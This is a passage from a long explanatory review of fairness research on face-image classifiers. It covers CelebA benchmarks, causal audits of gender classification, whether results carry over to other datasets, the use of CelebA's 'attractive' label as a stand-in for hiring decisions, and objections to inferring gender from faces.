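| Qwen2.5-VL (72B) | 68.76% | 66.02% | 4.70 | 92.69 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (34B) | 44.83% | 32.69% | 20.75 | 97.41 |

LLaVA has the best equalized-odds score in the table but the worst accuracy. It was wrong more than half the time, probably because it labeled most people's hair wavy, whatever their gender. About 68% of CelebA's images lack the "wavy hair" label, so a program that always answered no would have been about as accurate as Qwen and had a perfect equalized-odds score.

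The comparison also favours the classifier trained on CelebA, which could learn how the dataset's annotators separated wavy hair from straight. General models lack that training, and every mismatch with the annotators' labels counts as an error. On UTKFace, where the task was to identify gender, the general models did better than the classifier with standard training. Gemma 3 was right for 97.25% of the images, with a gap of 0.85 points between faces labelled white and the rest. The trained classifier was right for 92.75%, with a gap of 2.26 points.

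Making the models larger did not reliably narrow the gaps. Tan and colleagues tested these models on five datasets. On average across the datasets, LLaVA-1.6's accuracy rose from 68.2% in its smallest version to 70.8% in its largest, but its gap grew from 3.9 to 7.3 points. Llama 3.2's gap also grew, from 10.1 to 11.1 points. Gemma 3's gap shrank from 10.5 to 3.2 points, though its middle-sized version had an even smaller gap of 2.1 points. Differences between model families were usually larger than differences between sizes, so a developer who wants a smaller gap has more to gain from comparing families than from choosing a larger model.

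## Do results on these datasets carry over to other settings?

Beating a well-tuned baseline on CelebA, a single collection of celebrity photographs, does not by itself show that a method makes image classifiers fairer. The result must also hold for other pictures and other people, which researchers call external validity. And the gap the method narrowed must be unfairness in the ordinary sense, which is a question of construct validity, or whether a measure captures the concept it is said to measure.

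Experiments can test whether results carry over to other settings (external validity). They show that methods rank differently on different datasets, and even on two versions of the same dataset. Experiments alone cannot settle whether a benchmark measures fairness (construct validity), because that also depends on what people value.

### How the mix of pictures changes a gap

A group's error rate is an average over the different kinds of people in the group. If h stands for some other property, such as hair length, the error rate in group g is:

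$$E_g = \sum_h P(h \mid g)\, E_{g,h}$$

Suppose that a gender classifier is wrong for 10% of short-haired women and 2% of long-haired women, whatever their skin colour. In a test set where 60% of the darker-skinned women and 5% of the lighter-skinned women have short hair, its error rate is 6.8% for darker-skinned women and 2.4% for lighter-skinned women. The same classifier would show no gap in a test set where hair length does not vary with skin colour, and both measurements would be correct.

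In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020), Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues examined whether hair length could help explain the results of *Gender Shades*. The *Gender Shades* portraits of members of parliament include few men with long hair and almost no lighter-skinned women with short hair, so an audit that uses them cannot easily separate the effect of skin colour from that of hair length.

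To separate them, the researchers generated faces with StyleGAN2, a program that turns a list of numbers into a realistic portrait. People rated a sample of these faces for attributes such as age, skin colour and hair length, and the researchers then worked out which change to the numbers altered each attribute. Making a face more feminine might also lengthen the hair, so they adjusted the changes to reduce such side effects. They then made eight versions of each of 1,000 starting faces, covering every combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance, which gave 8,000 pictures.

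Paid raters then judged every picture. If the researchers had meant to produce a woman but the raters saw a man, "man" counted as the correct answer.

Balakrishnan and colleagues trained one gender classifier on CelebA and another on FairFace. On the real portraits, both did much worse on darker-skinned women than on other groups, as the commercial products had. On the generated adults, both still made more errors on women than on men, especially women with shorter hair, but skin tone had no consistent effect. The researchers also fitted a model that predicts the probability p of an error from all the rated attributes x at once:

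$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j$$

Each coefficient β<sub>j</sub> estimates the effect of one attribute with the others held fixed. Facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age had significant effects, but skin colour had a negligible one. For simplicity, the model assumes that each attribute acts separately, which the researchers know is false.

The two tests suggest different changes to the training set. An engineer who saw only the results on real portraits might add pictures of darker-skinned women. The results on generated faces suggest adding pictures of short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, as well as children and teenagers.

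These findings do not overturn *Gender Shades*, which measured how often software took darker-skinned women for men, whether their skin or their haircuts caused the errors. The experiment's main finding also has a weakness, because the generator tended to add earrings when it turned a darker-skinned man into a woman. A classifier could use the earrings as a clue, which might hide a real difficulty with darker-skinned women. The generator also often added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair. The researchers did not run the commercial products on the generated faces, so the cause of those products' errors remains unknown.

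### Can anyone remove gender from a picture?

Mitigation methods that hide gender from a classifier assume that the cues to gender can be found and removed. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (Meister, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on COCO and OpenImages, two large collections of everyday scenes. The researchers altered the pictures to leave only certain kinds of information and trained a new gender classifier on each altered version. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a higher "female" score to a random picture labelled female than to a random one labelled male. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

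| What the classifier could see in COCO | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4% |
| The person, with the background blacked out | 92.7% |
| A list of the objects in the picture | 75.4% |
| The person's silhouette | 74.8% |
| The background, with a rectangle covering the person | 70.8% |
| The picture shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels | 59.2% |
| A blank rectangle showing the person's size and position | 58.0% |
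| The average amounts of red, green and blue | 58.0% |

On OpenImages, a model that predicted gender from an image's average colour alone scored 59.1%. Meister and colleagues think colour helps because many pictures of men show grassy sports fields, while women more often appear in close-up.

Only some of these cues carry over between datasets. When a rectangle covered the person, a classifier trained on COCO had an AUC of 60.7% on OpenImages, which is above chance but ten points lower than on COCO. A method that learned to hide the cues in one dataset would therefore miss some of those in another.

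The researchers also examined an adversarial method that deletes the pixels most useful for guessing gender. Background made up 76.8% of the deleted pixels, partly because it fills most of a typical picture. If people cover about 15% of the image, as the paper's measurements roughly suggest, the method deleted about a third of the pixels showing people and a fifth of the rest. It concentrated on people but also removed a good deal of the scene that an object classifier needs.

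Meister and colleagues conclude that trying to make a classifier blind to gender is largely futile. They recommend methods that take gender into account, such as separate classifiers for each group, and measuring results group by group. Wang and colleagues' results on CelebA, where domain-independent training beat adversarial training, support this recommendation. But a detectable gender cue does not necessarily make a classifier less fair. A program that looks for umbrellas may ignore the colour of the grass, for example, and Meister and colleagues do not claim that every cue leads to unequal errors.

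### The same methods on other datasets

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender, in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026), compared five methods on five datasets, each with a misleading feature that a classifier could use as a shortcut:

- In Squares, which is artificial, the task is to judge the brightness of a small square, and the brightness of the background is misleading.
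- In CelebA Smiling, the opacity of an added watermark is misleading.
- In CelebA Blond, the misleading feature is gender.
- Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue with or without breast cancer. The colour cast, which differs between hospitals, is misleading.
- In Follicles, the task is to judge the maturity of ovarian follicles, and their size is misleading.

Every dataset except Follicles came in two versions. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class had the misleading feature and 98% of the other lacked it. In the asymmetric version, half of one class had the feature, but only 2% of the other did. Each version had 800 training images and 200 validation images, so the smallest groups had eight training images and two validation images.

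Delzer and Bender trained a standard network on each version and then applied each method to it, including DFR and group DRO. P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the misleading feature and removes it, while RR-ClArC penalises the network's sensitivity to that direction. CFKD uses an image generator to change each picture until the classifier's answer changes. A teacher then checks whether the true answer changed too. If it did not, CFKD adds the changed picture to the training set with its original label.

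The table shows the mean of the four groups' accuracies before correction and the change in percentage points from each method. Methods that need group labels were given correct ones.

| Dataset | Accuracy before correction | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | +1.0 | +10.2 | +27.5 | +28.5 | +43.4 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | +5.8 | +9.0 | +17.1 | +24.3 | +23.4 |
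| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | +6.2 | +5.0 | +14.6 | +17.4 | +28.3 |
| CelebA Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | −1.2 | +4.6 | +6.2 | +21.1 | +27.2 |
| CelebA Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | +0.4 | +0.3 | +1.7 | +1.8 | +6.4 |
| CelebA Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.9 | +2.4 | +11.0 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | +7.9 | +17.3 | +16.8 | +26.0 | +23.4 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | +6.4 | +5.6 | +6.1 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
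| Follicles | 72.5% | +10.2 | +6.7 | +4.1 | +7.3 | +11.4 |

Someone choosing a method by its CelebA results would pick CFKD, which came first in all four versions. On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD gained nothing, and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. DFR gained the most on that dataset, although it barely helped on CelebA Blond and made results worse on one version of CelebA Smiling. The five methods rank in almost the reverse order on asymmetric Camelyon17 as on asymmetric CelebA Blond, but three of them were within 0.3 points of each other on CelebA Blond, too close to rank.

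Changing the group proportions alone altered the ranking. RR-ClArC gained 26 points on the symmetric version of Camelyon17 and lost 0.3 on the asymmetric version, although both versions use the same kind of images and the same task.

The amount of data also mattered. DFR's retraining set had only eight pictures per group in most of these tests but 93 in Follicles, where DFR came second. DFR's inventors recommend retraining on new pictures, but Delzer and Bender reused training pictures to give every method the same data.

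This setup favoured some methods over others, so the table is better evidence that rankings change than that CFKD is best. CFKD's teacher was a classifier trained on balanced data, used in place of a human expert, but CFKD did not receive the group labels that the other four methods did. Bender also led the work that introduced CFKD. Each version had only one starting network, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

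### When the population changes

A method can lose its effect in a new setting even if the classifier makes exactly the same kinds of error there. Demographic parity shows why. If a share π<sub>a</sub> of group a has the label, the classifier says yes to this share of the group:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = \text{TPR}_a\,\pi_a + \text{FPR}_a\,(1-\pi_a)$$

A classifier corrected to satisfy demographic parity on CelebA can violate it in a population where the label is distributed differently. In CelebA, 68% of the women and 28% of the men are labeled "attractive". A classifier for this label with true and false positive rates of 80% and 20% for women, and 95% and 47.5% for men, would predict "attractive" for 60.8% of each gender, which satisfies demographic parity. In a population where half of each gender has the label, the same error rates would produce positive predictions for 50% of the women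 and 71% of the men, a 21-point gap in the opposite direction from the one corrected on CelebA.

A change in how common the label is would not alone affect equalized odds, because true and false positive rates do not depend on it. But these rates often change under covariate shift, where the images themselves look different. Researchers distinguish this from correlation shift, where the link between the label and the sensitive attribute changes.

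*Face4FairShifts* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset for testing both kinds of shift together, with 100,000 faces in four styles (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches). The photographs include 30,000 from CelebA. At least three annotators labelled each image, and the majority decided the label. The researchers trained six methods designed for such shifts on three styles, tested them on the fourth, and averaged the results over the four choices of test style. In telling elderly faces from others, accuracy ranged from 74.6% to 82.3% across the methods, and the equalized-odds gap between men and women ranged from 13.2 to 15.4 points.

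The six methods tested on an unseen style had demographic parity gaps of 12.5 to about 15 points, while five other methods had gaps of 7.1 to 9.2 points in a separate test with no unseen style. This suggests that methods are less fair when the style changes, but the two tests used different methods, so the change in style may not explain the whole difference. Few developers will train a program on photographs and use it on cartoons, so a change of camera or country would be a more realistic test, though probably a milder one.

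*When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?* (2025) gives a more hopeful result. It defines when two problems with different subjects have equivalent biases, and reports that worst-group accuracy differed by less than 3% between such problems. If that holds widely, a method's success on CelebA could predict its success elsewhere, provided that the groups and misleading features are distributed in an equivalent way. But a developer would have to know those distributions in the new setting, which usually means collecting group labels there, and could then use the labels to test the method directly.

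### Is a smaller gap the same thing as fairness?

Even if a result held for every image dataset, the question of construct validity would remain. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) borrow the idea of a construct from the social sciences, where it means something that researchers cannot observe directly, such as socioeconomic status. They must infer it from things they can observe, such as income, and this requires assumptions.

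A wrong assumption can do harm even if every recorded number is right. Jacobs and Wallach describe a British benefits system that counted claimants' pay over a rolling month. If someone received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April, the system could record both payments correctly but still treat them as £2,000 of monthly income and cut the person's benefit.

Fairness is also a construct, and people disagree about what it is and how to measure it. Two researchers can agree that fairness means treating equally qualified people alike but disagree about which statistic captures this best. If one of them instead thinks fairness means equal shares for each group, they disagree about values, and better statistics will not resolve that. Jacobs and Wallach want such disagreements stated openly, because people affected by a system can join a debate about values more easily than one about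 formulas.

*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) identifies three common but often incompatible ways to define the fairness problem for images. Zietlow and colleagues try to raise each group's accuracy on test pictures from the same source as the training pictures. Other researchers want a classifier to ignore a known misleading link, as in the blond-hair test. Still others compare the rates of positive or true positive answers between groups, regardless of accuracy. Researchers use CelebA for all three purposes, so two papers can both report greater fairness on it while using different definitions.

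The primer proposes drawing a diagram of what causes what and having an expert mark each path as fair or unfair. The fairest classifier is then the one that would do best on data without the unfair paths. Whether a path is fair depends on how the classifier is used. A doctor can properly treat a patient's sex as evidence about breast cancer, but an employer usually shouldn't treat it as evidence about an applicant.

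*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) warns against moving a tool from one social setting to another as if the setting made no difference. It also argues that when computer scientists treat a program as just inputs and outputs, they leave out the people and institutions that help decide whether an outcome is fair. For example, a program might estimate the risk of reoffending equally well for two groups of defendants, but the decisions can still be unfair if judges follow its advice for one group and overrule it for the other.

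CelebA includes no judges, applicants or appeals process, so a test on it can examine only the classifier. Software tools for assessing models have a milder version of this limitation. According to *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, the software is most applicable to unequal allocation and unequal quality of service because those harms are easiest to measure.

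### Refuting a method without certifying one

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues criticise the use of narrow tests to support broad claims. Their main examples are ImageNet, which many researchers treat as a test of general visual recognition, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks that its makers presented as a test of general language understanding. They argue that no dataset can stand for a general ability, because any dataset is finite and reflects its makers' choices, which often depend on what data were easy to get.

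They contrast this with the shared tests of the 1980s, which had a practical task, such as transcribing speech or translating text, so people could ask whether the test resembled that task in real use. "Fairness in computer vision" is not a specific task like these, so the same objection applies when a paper uses CelebA to show that a method is fair in general.

Raji and colleagues concede that benchmarks are useful, and a defender of CelebA can argue that it is useful for showing that a method fails. The claim that a method stops classifiers from relying on misleading features applies to every dataset, so one clear failure refutes it, although no number of successes can prove it. Failures are clearest in controlled tests, where researchers know which feature the classifier should use.

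On Squares, Delzer and Bender could plot the classifier's answer for every combination of square and background brightness. For the symmetric version, the plot barely changed after DFR, and average group accuracy rose only from 51.1% to 52.1%. With photographs of people, wrong labels or an unrecorded feature might have explained such a result.

Even so, a failed test is evidence against a method only as the researchers applied it. In most of these tests, the network already classified all 32 pictures used to retrain it correctly, so DFR had almost no error to learn from. DFR failed on Squares with a few reused pictures, but it might still work with many new ones.

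Success in a controlled test is more limited evidence that a method will work elsewhere. Tan and colleagues found that no single mitigation method performed best on all seven of their datasets, so the best method in one test may well not be the best in another. But researchers can use controlled tests to decide what to try next on ordinary photographs. If hair length explains many of the errors that Balakrishnan and colleagues studied, adding short-haired women of all skin colours to the training set should lower the error rate for darker-skinned women in real portraits.

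## Can predicting attractiveness stand in for a real decision?

Some fairness researchers use CelebA's "attractive" label as a stand-in for decisions such as hiring. The two can have the same statistics, but they differ in most of what makes a hiring decision fair or unfair. The label also seems to reflect a double standard about age, which neither equalized odds nor demographic parity can detect.

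### The case for the stand-in

In *Fairness GAN*, Sattigeri and colleagues argued that predicting attractiveness could stand in for a real decision. They were concerned with allocative harm, which comes from an unequal distribution of goods or opportunities, and their examples included software that grades essays or screens job applicants by voice and video. To test their method on photographs, they needed a label that recorded a favourable or unfavourable decision about a person. Most of CelebA's labels, such as "bald" and "pointy nose", only describe a face. "Attractive" was the only one that recorded a human judgement of quality, so they treated it "just like a hiring decision", though they acknowledged that it had shortcomings.

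One method trains an image generator to produce faces, each with an "attractive" label. Another network tries to predict the person's gender from that label alone, and the generator is trained to make it fail. The researchers then train a classifier on the generated data. They report that the demographic parity gap fell from 4.5 to 2.6 points, but their measure compares error rates, not how often the classifier labels each group attractive. Their published error rates imply that the classifier labeled 71% of women and 21% of men attractive before the correction, and 71% and 32% after it. The demographic parity gap as usually defined therefore shrank from 50 to 39 points, while the overall error rate rose from 20% to 29%.

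De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, invented a hiring decision instead. Their model predicts named attributes from a picture and works out its answer from them by following a diagram of causes. In their story, a role calls for an actor with a pointy nose, but the hiring manager prefers people who are attractive or heavily made up. They built two new labels from CelebA's existing ones:

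$$\text{Qualified} = \text{Attractive} \;\text{or}\; (\text{Heavy Makeup and Lipstick})$$

$$\text{Should be Hired} = \text{Qualified and Pointy Nose}$$

Here attractiveness is the source of the bias, not the outcome. The researchers measured how much the hiring answer changed when they switched "attractive" on or off, then repeated the measurement with "qualified" held fixed. The effect fell to zero in their model but stayed between 12 and 22 points in three competing models.

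The zero follows from the model's design, because attractiveness can affect hiring only through "qualified" in its diagram. Fixing "qualified" at "no" would also give zero, although the formula would then reject everybody. The experiment is still a reasonable test of whether an engineer can block a known influence, since the researchers wrote the rule themselves. It is weaker as a model of hiring, because the only legitimate requirement in the story is a pointy nose, which CelebA labels inconsistently on 17% of duplicate pictures.

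### How hiring differs

An employer chooses among people who applied, and may have to defend the choice in court. CelebA's annotators were paid to sort pictures of celebrities they did not know, who had not applied for anything and cannot appeal the labels.

Labeling a face attractive also doesn't allocate anything. An employer who hires more men for a fixed number of posts must hire fewer women, but annotators could have called every face attractive. They also judged pictures rather than people, so a celebrity with 20 pictures can be labeled attractive in some and unattractive in others.

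Predicting attractiveness also differs from a real decision such as lending because no later event shows whether an annotator was right to call a face attractive. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalized odds for outcomes such as loan defaults, which a bank can observe. They defend a classifier that predicts every outcome correctly, even if the outcomes differ by group, because it "can hardly be considered discriminatory as it represents the actual outcome". A past hiring decision is a less reliable label than loan repayment, since the manager may have been prejudiced, but researchers can at least compare it with how well the people hired did the job.

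Kolling, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Facial Analysis Systems by Incorporating Label Diversity*, tried to judge attractiveness more objectively. They measured CelebA faces for symmetry, for closeness to the golden ratio (about 1.618), and for agreement with the proportions that Renaissance artists recommended. They labeled a face attractive if it came within a chosen distance of the ideal. They then combined classifiers trained on these labels with one trained on CelebA's own labels, and reported better fairness scores.

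Kolling and colleagues chose the distances to split the faces as evenly as possible into attractive and unattractive, so the cut-offs do not come from evidence about what people find attractive. The measurements also had similar distributions for men and women, which would tend to narrow a gender gap whether or not the measurements capture beauty. To defend a common standard, the paper cites research showing that people largely agree about attractiveness, even across cultures. But the two annotators who relabelled a sample of CelebA disagreed on 38% of the faces.

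It is also unclear what equality would mean, because being called attractive is not always an advantage. Rajabi and colleagues read the 40-point gap in "attractive" labels as bias against men, which would be a natural reading if the label were a job offer. Doh and Karagianni (2024), in *My Kind of Woman*, cite a test of Google's image-labelling service on pictures of members of Congress, in which men got labels such as "official" and women got labels such as "hairstyle" or "beauty". Getting more of these labels doesn't help women who want to be taken seriously as politicians.

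### Equal error rates or equal positive rates

If researchers accept the stand-in anyway, they still have to choose a fairness measure. Suppose a classifier satisfies equalized odds, with the same true positive rate t and false positive rate f for both genders. If π is the share of each gender with the "attractive" label, the gap in positive answers is:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid \text{woman}) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid \text{man}) = (t-f)(\pi_w-\pi_m)$$

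A classifier that reproduces every CelebA label has t = 1 and f = 0, so its predictions keep the full 40-point gap in the labels. With t = 0.8 and f = 0.2, the gap is 24 points. It disappears only when t = f, meaning the classifier predicts "attractive" equally often for faces with and without the label.

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, illustrate the conflict between the two measures with an imaginary bank. Among its applicants, 33% of experienced workers and 10% of young workers repay their mortgages on time. In one example, the bank selects 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not, in each group. This satisfies both measures, but the bank is no better at choosing applicants who would repay than if it had used a lottery.

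The choice of measure depends on how far one trusts the labels. Bargh and colleagues note that equalized odds needs reliable labels. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends demographic parity when flawed or biased measurement makes the labels untrustworthy. Demographic parity therefore seems the better choice for "attractive", though equal rates would not remove the label bias suggested by an audit.

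### Age counts more against women

Park and He examined whether the same traits go with the "attractive" label for women and for men. They first grouped the other 39 attributes by how they occur together. If r is the correlation between two attributes, the distance between them is:

$$d = \frac{1-r}{2}$$

The distance between two attributes ranges from 0 if they always match to 1 if they never do. The researchers merged the closest attributes step by step and settled on seven bundles, because further splitting made the bundles only slightly more uniform. They assigned each image to the bundle with the largest share of its attributes present in the image.

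They then fitted a regression to all 202,599 images. For an image in bundle k, with M = 1 for men and 0 for women, it estimates the probability p of an "attractive" label:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_k + \gamma M + \delta_k M$$

The bundle of youth, makeup and smiling is the reference, so its β<sub>k</sub> and δ<sub>k</sub> are zero. For every other bundle, δ<sub>k</sub> measures how differently the move from the reference bundle affects men and women. The coefficients give these probabilities:

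| Bundle | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Youth, makeup, smiling | 0.747 | 0.284 |
| Brown hair, bangs | 0.604 | 0.404 |
| Pale skin | 0.779 | 0.497 |
| Narrow eyes, blurry picture | 0.270 | 0.100 |
| Black hair, straight hair, bushy eyebrows | 0.642 | 0.393 |
| Ageing, facial hair, heavier build | 0.059 | 0.099 |
| Hat | 0.346 | 0.135 |

For women, the probability falls from 0.747 with the youthful bundle to 0.059 with the ageing one. For men, it falls from 0.284 to 0.099. The odds, p/(1 − p), fall by a factor of 47 for women and 3.6 for men, so the factor for women is 13 times as large (95% interval 6 to 28).

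The women's figure of 0.059 is based on very few images. The published coefficients and standard errors match seven "attractive" labels among 119 images, some of which may show the same woman. With so few images, chance could explain why women score below men in the ageing bundle, but not why women's rate falls so much further than men's. Park and He found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis without using "Male" to form the bundles, although only 255 of the 21,030 images in the new ageing bundle showed women.

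A more serious problem is that the men and women in this bundle may not be comparable. A man can be in it because of stubble, sideburns and a necktie, while a woman probably needs several labels such as "gray hair" and "double chin", so she may look older or heavier than the men. The regression does not adjust for this. It has a separate term for every combination of bundle and gender, so it just reproduces the share of "attractive" labels in each. Park and He say their results do not show that similar people would get different labels because of their perceived sex, and they draw no conclusions about the annotators' intentions.

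Comparing men and women with the same "young" label would not solve the problem, because Ramaswamy and colleagues classed that label as gender-dependent too.

The larger bundles give stronger evidence that the label depends on different traits for women and men. The rate in the bundle of brown hair and bangs is 14 points lower than in the youthful bundle for women, but 12 points higher for men.

Park and He found related differences in models that predict "attractive" from the other labels. They trained one model on women and another on men, then used SHAP to divide each prediction into contributions from single attributes. Smiling, lipstick and an oval face generally raised the score for women and lowered it for men. "Chubby" lowered the score for women but had little effect or raised it slightly for men.

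They also trained a classifier on the pictures themselves and made heat maps for its 64 highest-scoring faces in each of four groups. The classifier was most sensitive to the area around the nose and mouth for young women, and to the upper forehead for older men. This is the weakest part of the audit, because a heat map shows where a classifier is sensitive but not which trait it uses there.

### Why the usual measures miss the double standard

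A classifier that reproduced all of CelebA's labels would mark 75% of the women in the youthful bundle as attractive and 6% of those in the ageing bundle. It would still satisfy equalized odds, because a classifier does well on that criterion by copying the labels, including any double standard in them.

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the same problem with deliberately distorted labels. The researchers used 30,000 CelebA pictures with masks, which mark the pixels that belong to a face, and shrank the masks for some or all of the women. A model trained on these masks learns to make women's masks too small. The standard score can miss this error because it compares the model's output with similarly shrunken masks.

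Faces make this problem worse because they usually reveal perceived gender. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) analyses models that score applications after learning from biased human evaluations. Even a model that estimates those evaluations perfectly tends to inherit more of the bias if its input reveals an applicant's group. A classifier that learns from photographs of faces can therefore easily learn a separate standard for women.

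Equal rates of "attractive" labels would not remove the double standard either. Suppose half the women and half the men in a test set are young. A classifier labels 90% of the young women and 10% of the older women attractive, but 55% of the young men and 45% of the older men. It labels half of each gender attractive, which satisfies demographic parity, yet age lowers the rate by 80 percentage points for women and 10 for men. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) makes the general point that equal rates for a whole group do not guarantee equal rates for its subgroups. Park and He therefore want researchers to examine the standards behind such labels instead of imposing equal rates.

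Sattigeri and colleagues' generated faces show that a fairness correction can change the faces without changing the standard of attractiveness. After the correction for demographic parity, the average man's face had fuller lips, bigger eyes and a less defined jaw. In another test, they tried to equalise true positive rates between lighter-skinned and darker-skinned groups. The gap narrowed from 11.6 to 8.5 points, but the average "attractive" face in the darker-skinned group came out slightly lighter than the one in the lighter-skinned group, so the correction would satisfy few people who object to a preference for light skin.

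### The defence from statistical form

The best defence of using attractiveness as a stand-in is that a fairness method never uses the meaning of a label. It receives pictures, a group for each picture, and a column of ones and zeros. Renaming the column "hired" would not change any of the calculations.

Sattigeri and colleagues rely on this idea in a test with drawings of power outlets from the online game *Quick, Draw!*. The "decision" was whether the game had recognised the drawing, and the sensitive attribute was the player's country. They note that software seems to have made this decision but call that "irrelevant", since a person could have made it. Hardt and colleagues call measures such as equalized odds and demographic parity "oblivious", because they depend only on the labels, the predictions and the groups. They also prove that such measures are limited, because two situations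 can have identical statistics even though one seems fair and the other does not.

The defence supports claims about statistics. A test on "attractive" can show that a method narrows a chosen gap when the target is correlated with gender, and how much this reduces agreement with the labels. It can also show that the method works on photographs, which mattered to Sattigeri and colleagues because earlier ways of correcting training data did not scale to images. It cannot show that the method would make hiring fairer, or that agreeing less with the labels is a real loss.

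Even the statistical claims may not carry over to real decisions, whose data can look very different. Sattigeri and colleagues also tested their method on the yellow and red cards that referees had given to 1,501 football players, with skin tone as the sensitive attribute. An ordinary classifier was wrong 46% of the time, since it is hard to predict a player's fouls from his face. Correcting for demographic parity raised the error rate to 51% and widened the gap in false negative rates between skin-tone groups from about 1 percentage point to 20. On CelebA, the same correction had narrowed the gap between men and women from 29 points to 23.

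The defence also removes the original reason for choosing "attractive", that it records a human judgement of quality. If a label's meaning makes no difference, "smiling" would work as well, and annotators disagree about it much less often. The differences between judging attractiveness and hiring count against using one to stand in for the other if meaning does matter.

A test of a method for correcting prejudiced judgements needs both prejudiced judgements and correct answers to score the method against. A researcher could defend CelebA's attractiveness labels as a source of prejudiced judgements, but the dataset has no correct answers for attractiveness comparable to the exam results that Adriaensen and colleagues had for their students.

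## What are the objections to predicting gender, race and other traits from faces?

Critics of fairness tests argue that software should not predict gender, race or character from a face at all, even if its error rates are equal across groups. Researchers who run the tests usually don't question the task. The critics have good evidence that labels based on appearance often contradict how people describe themselves. The best reply is that such labels record how people look to others, which is often what someone studying discrimination needs to know. This justifies using the labels to measure unfairness, but not building products that assign them.

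### Gender read from appearance

Software that recognises gender usually labels people male or female based on how they look. *The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) examined 58 papers on such software, published in seven leading journals and conferences between 1995 and 2017. Of these, 94.8% treated gender as having only two categories, 72.4% as unchangeable and 60.3% as visible in the body. These assumptions leave out non-binary people, who are not simply men or women, and misdescribe many trans people, whose gender differs from the sex assigned to them at birth.

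The percentages imply that about 30 of the 58 papers used gender recognition only to test a more general technique, much as fairness researchers use CelebA. All but one of these papers treated gender as binary.

*Fairness through Feedback*, a 2025 paper on misgendering, reproduces the results of a 2019 test by Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, who measured how often commercial services get trans people's gender wrong. They collected 350 public Instagram photographs for each of seven hashtags that people had used to describe their own gender, and submitted them to four services. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) lists the share of correct answers, which gives these error rates:

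| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 0.6% | 4.9% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| #man | 4.6% | 1.7% | 2.6% | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| #transwoman | 9.4% | 22.6% | 5.7% | 12.9% | 12.6% |
| #transman | 38.3% | 24.0% | 28.6% | 27.1% | 29.5% |

The services could answer only "male" or "female", so they were wrong about everyone who used the other three hashtags, #nonbinary, #genderqueer and #agender.

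These differences are too large to be due to chance. Amazon's service misclassified 134 of the 350 trans men, compared with 16 of the 350 people who used #man. But the figures describe the products of 2019. People who tag their pictures #transman may look different, on average, from trans men in general, and some of the people who used #man may be trans.

An ordinary fairness audit could easily miss such errors. If one man in 200 were trans and a classifier had the average error rates in the table, including trans men would raise the error rate for all men only from 2.4% to 2.5%.

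The consequences depend on how people use the software. Keyes describes proposals to install it at the entrances of toilets and changing rooms, where it would alert an operator if someone of the "wrong" gender came in. For a trans person, that could lead to a confrontation with security staff or the police. Another proposal was for billboards that show cars to men and dresses to women. Keyes argues that errors which fall mainly on one group are discrimination, even if every program makes some errors and trans people are a small part of the population. Keyes adds that trans people already face similar errors almost everywhere else.

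Some researchers have tried to fix gender classifiers. *Gender Classification and Bias Mitigation in Facial Images* (2020) describes a classifier with an added non-binary class, but the added class works only if non-binary people look different from everyone else. *Fairness through Feedback* argues that earlier fixes neglect the relationship between the system and the person it classifies, which matters because gender is self-identified.

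Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker would prefer companies to drop gender labels and use specific ones such as "long hair" or "make-up", according to SciTechDaily. These describe appearance rather than identity, but annotators can apply them less consistently. When Qraitem and colleagues checked CelebA's "heavy makeup" label, their annotators disagreed with it about a third of the time.

### Why a consistent "Male" label may not record gender

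CelebA's "Male" label is among its most consistent, but annotators who share conventions about hair, beards, makeup and clothes will agree on the label even when it doesn't match the person's gender.

If 1% of the people in a dataset looked to every viewer like a gender that is not their own, their labels would be wrong, but duplicate pictures of them would have matching labels, any two annotators would agree, and an audit by new viewers would find no errors. Wu and colleagues' estimate that 4.2% of CelebA's "Male" labels were errors leaves out such cases because it came from comparing one set of viewers with another.

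Cleaning the labels can introduce errors. Liu and Guo's method of correcting "male" labels assumes that a person's gender never changes, so if a celebrity has transitioned, the method could overwrite correct labels on some of that person's pictures.

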